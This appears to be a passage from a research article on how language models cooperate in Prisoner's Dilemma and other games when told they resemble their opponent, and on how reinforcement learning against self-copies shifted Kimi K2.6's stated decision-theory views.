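| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from 0% to 100%, which it reaches at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0% |
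| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays at 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

An evidential reasoner needs to know what "60 per cent similar" means before it can decide. If the other player copies the reasoner with probability *s* and otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so the reasoner should cooperate when *s* is above 50 per cent. If the other player does the opposite when it doesn't copy, the threshold is 75 per cent, as in the earlier calculation. Kundu and colleagues found that models usually made the first assumption in their written reasoning and occasionally the second.

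The best evidence that some models calculate comes from changing the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then to 10, and raised the temptation to defect by the same amount, the 50 per cent threshold fell to 20 and 10 per cent. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then began to cooperate almost every time at scores between 10 and 30 per cent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it had no real effect on the models' choices. These results would be hard to explain if the word "similar" merely made the models friendlier.

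The written reasoning also suggests self-interest. According to another model's classification of the justifications, the players nearly always considered their own payoff and rarely the total for both. At high similarity, up to 96 per cent of the reasoning relied on the idea that similar players would decide alike. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning followed causal decision theory even at 100 per cent similarity. It started from the premise that both players would reason identically and concluded that both would defect.

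But some models behaved differently when the same information was worded differently. When told how "different" the other player was instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only if the difference was zero, and Claude Haiku never cooperated. Cooperation also fell in a public goods game, where three players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. Gemini still contributed at high rates once similarity reached 60 per cent, but DeepSeek's and Gemma's contribution rates never exceeded 42 per cent, and Claude Haiku stopped contributing. The other three games were Chicken, the stag hunt (where two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but one who goes after it alone gets nothing) and a price-setting game.

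The source of the similarity score made little difference to the models' choices, which is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to use similarity to encourage cooperation. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from one of ten sources, including tests of moral judgement, Newcomblike questions, and sequences of coin tosses or die rolls assigned to each player at random. Matching coin tosses are no evidence that two players will choose alike, so EDT gives no reason to cooperate because of them. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to these random scores anyway. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly did not, but when the random sequences matched perfectly, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent. An opponent could exploit such models by inventing a similarity score and then defecting.

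Genuine similarity scores produced mixed results. When Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers and told the models the result before they played, average payoffs ranged from 1.02, almost complete defection, to 1.73. The low figure came from a very hard test of academic knowledge, on which the models often disagreed. When the models instead judged their own similarity after reading each other's answers and reasoning on that test, the average payoff rose to 1.62. They judged themselves to be much more alike than their rate of matching answers suggested.

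Google researchers, including several who developed embedded equilibria, have since tested models that infer similarity from records of past play. Such records would be harder to fake than a single number.

### Stated views and conduct

Attitude questions record what a model says in a discussion. Games record what it chooses, but nobody loses anything if it chooses badly, as in the surrogate-goal experiments, and it can recognise a famous puzzle that it has read about many times. Neither kind of test therefore shows what a model would do with something at stake. Comparing the two is still useful, because training that changes a model's conduct may also change the views it expresses.

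*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* tested this by training Kimi K2.6, one of the models that cooperated with similar players, on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers, scored each one by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

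Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. Their scores are:

Cooperate: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ 0.47

Defect: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

The group's average is 0.75, so training discourages cooperation and reinforces defection. The same happens in any mixed group, even though the answers would each score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. Kimi was trained with a different method from the learners that Bell and colleagues studied, but the same pressure applied. Bell and colleagues note that when a learner plays against an opponent with the same policy, its policy is ratifiable only if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

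After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to answer that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers changed from agreeing with EDT to agreeing with CDT, and two changed the other way. The net change of 22 is about 32 per cent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT, so most of Kimi's earlier answers stayed the same.

The experimenters designed the training to make any effect easy to detect, and don't know how large it would be in a commercial model's training. Developers are unlikely to use games this artificial, but they may train models alongside copies of themselves on a much larger scale. The incentive to defect would probably be weaker and less consistent in that setting, and other training might override it.

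Even the trained model's stated view depended on the question. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, Kimi said yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training. It never said yes when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, and in its written reasoning it usually concluded that cooperation was rational.
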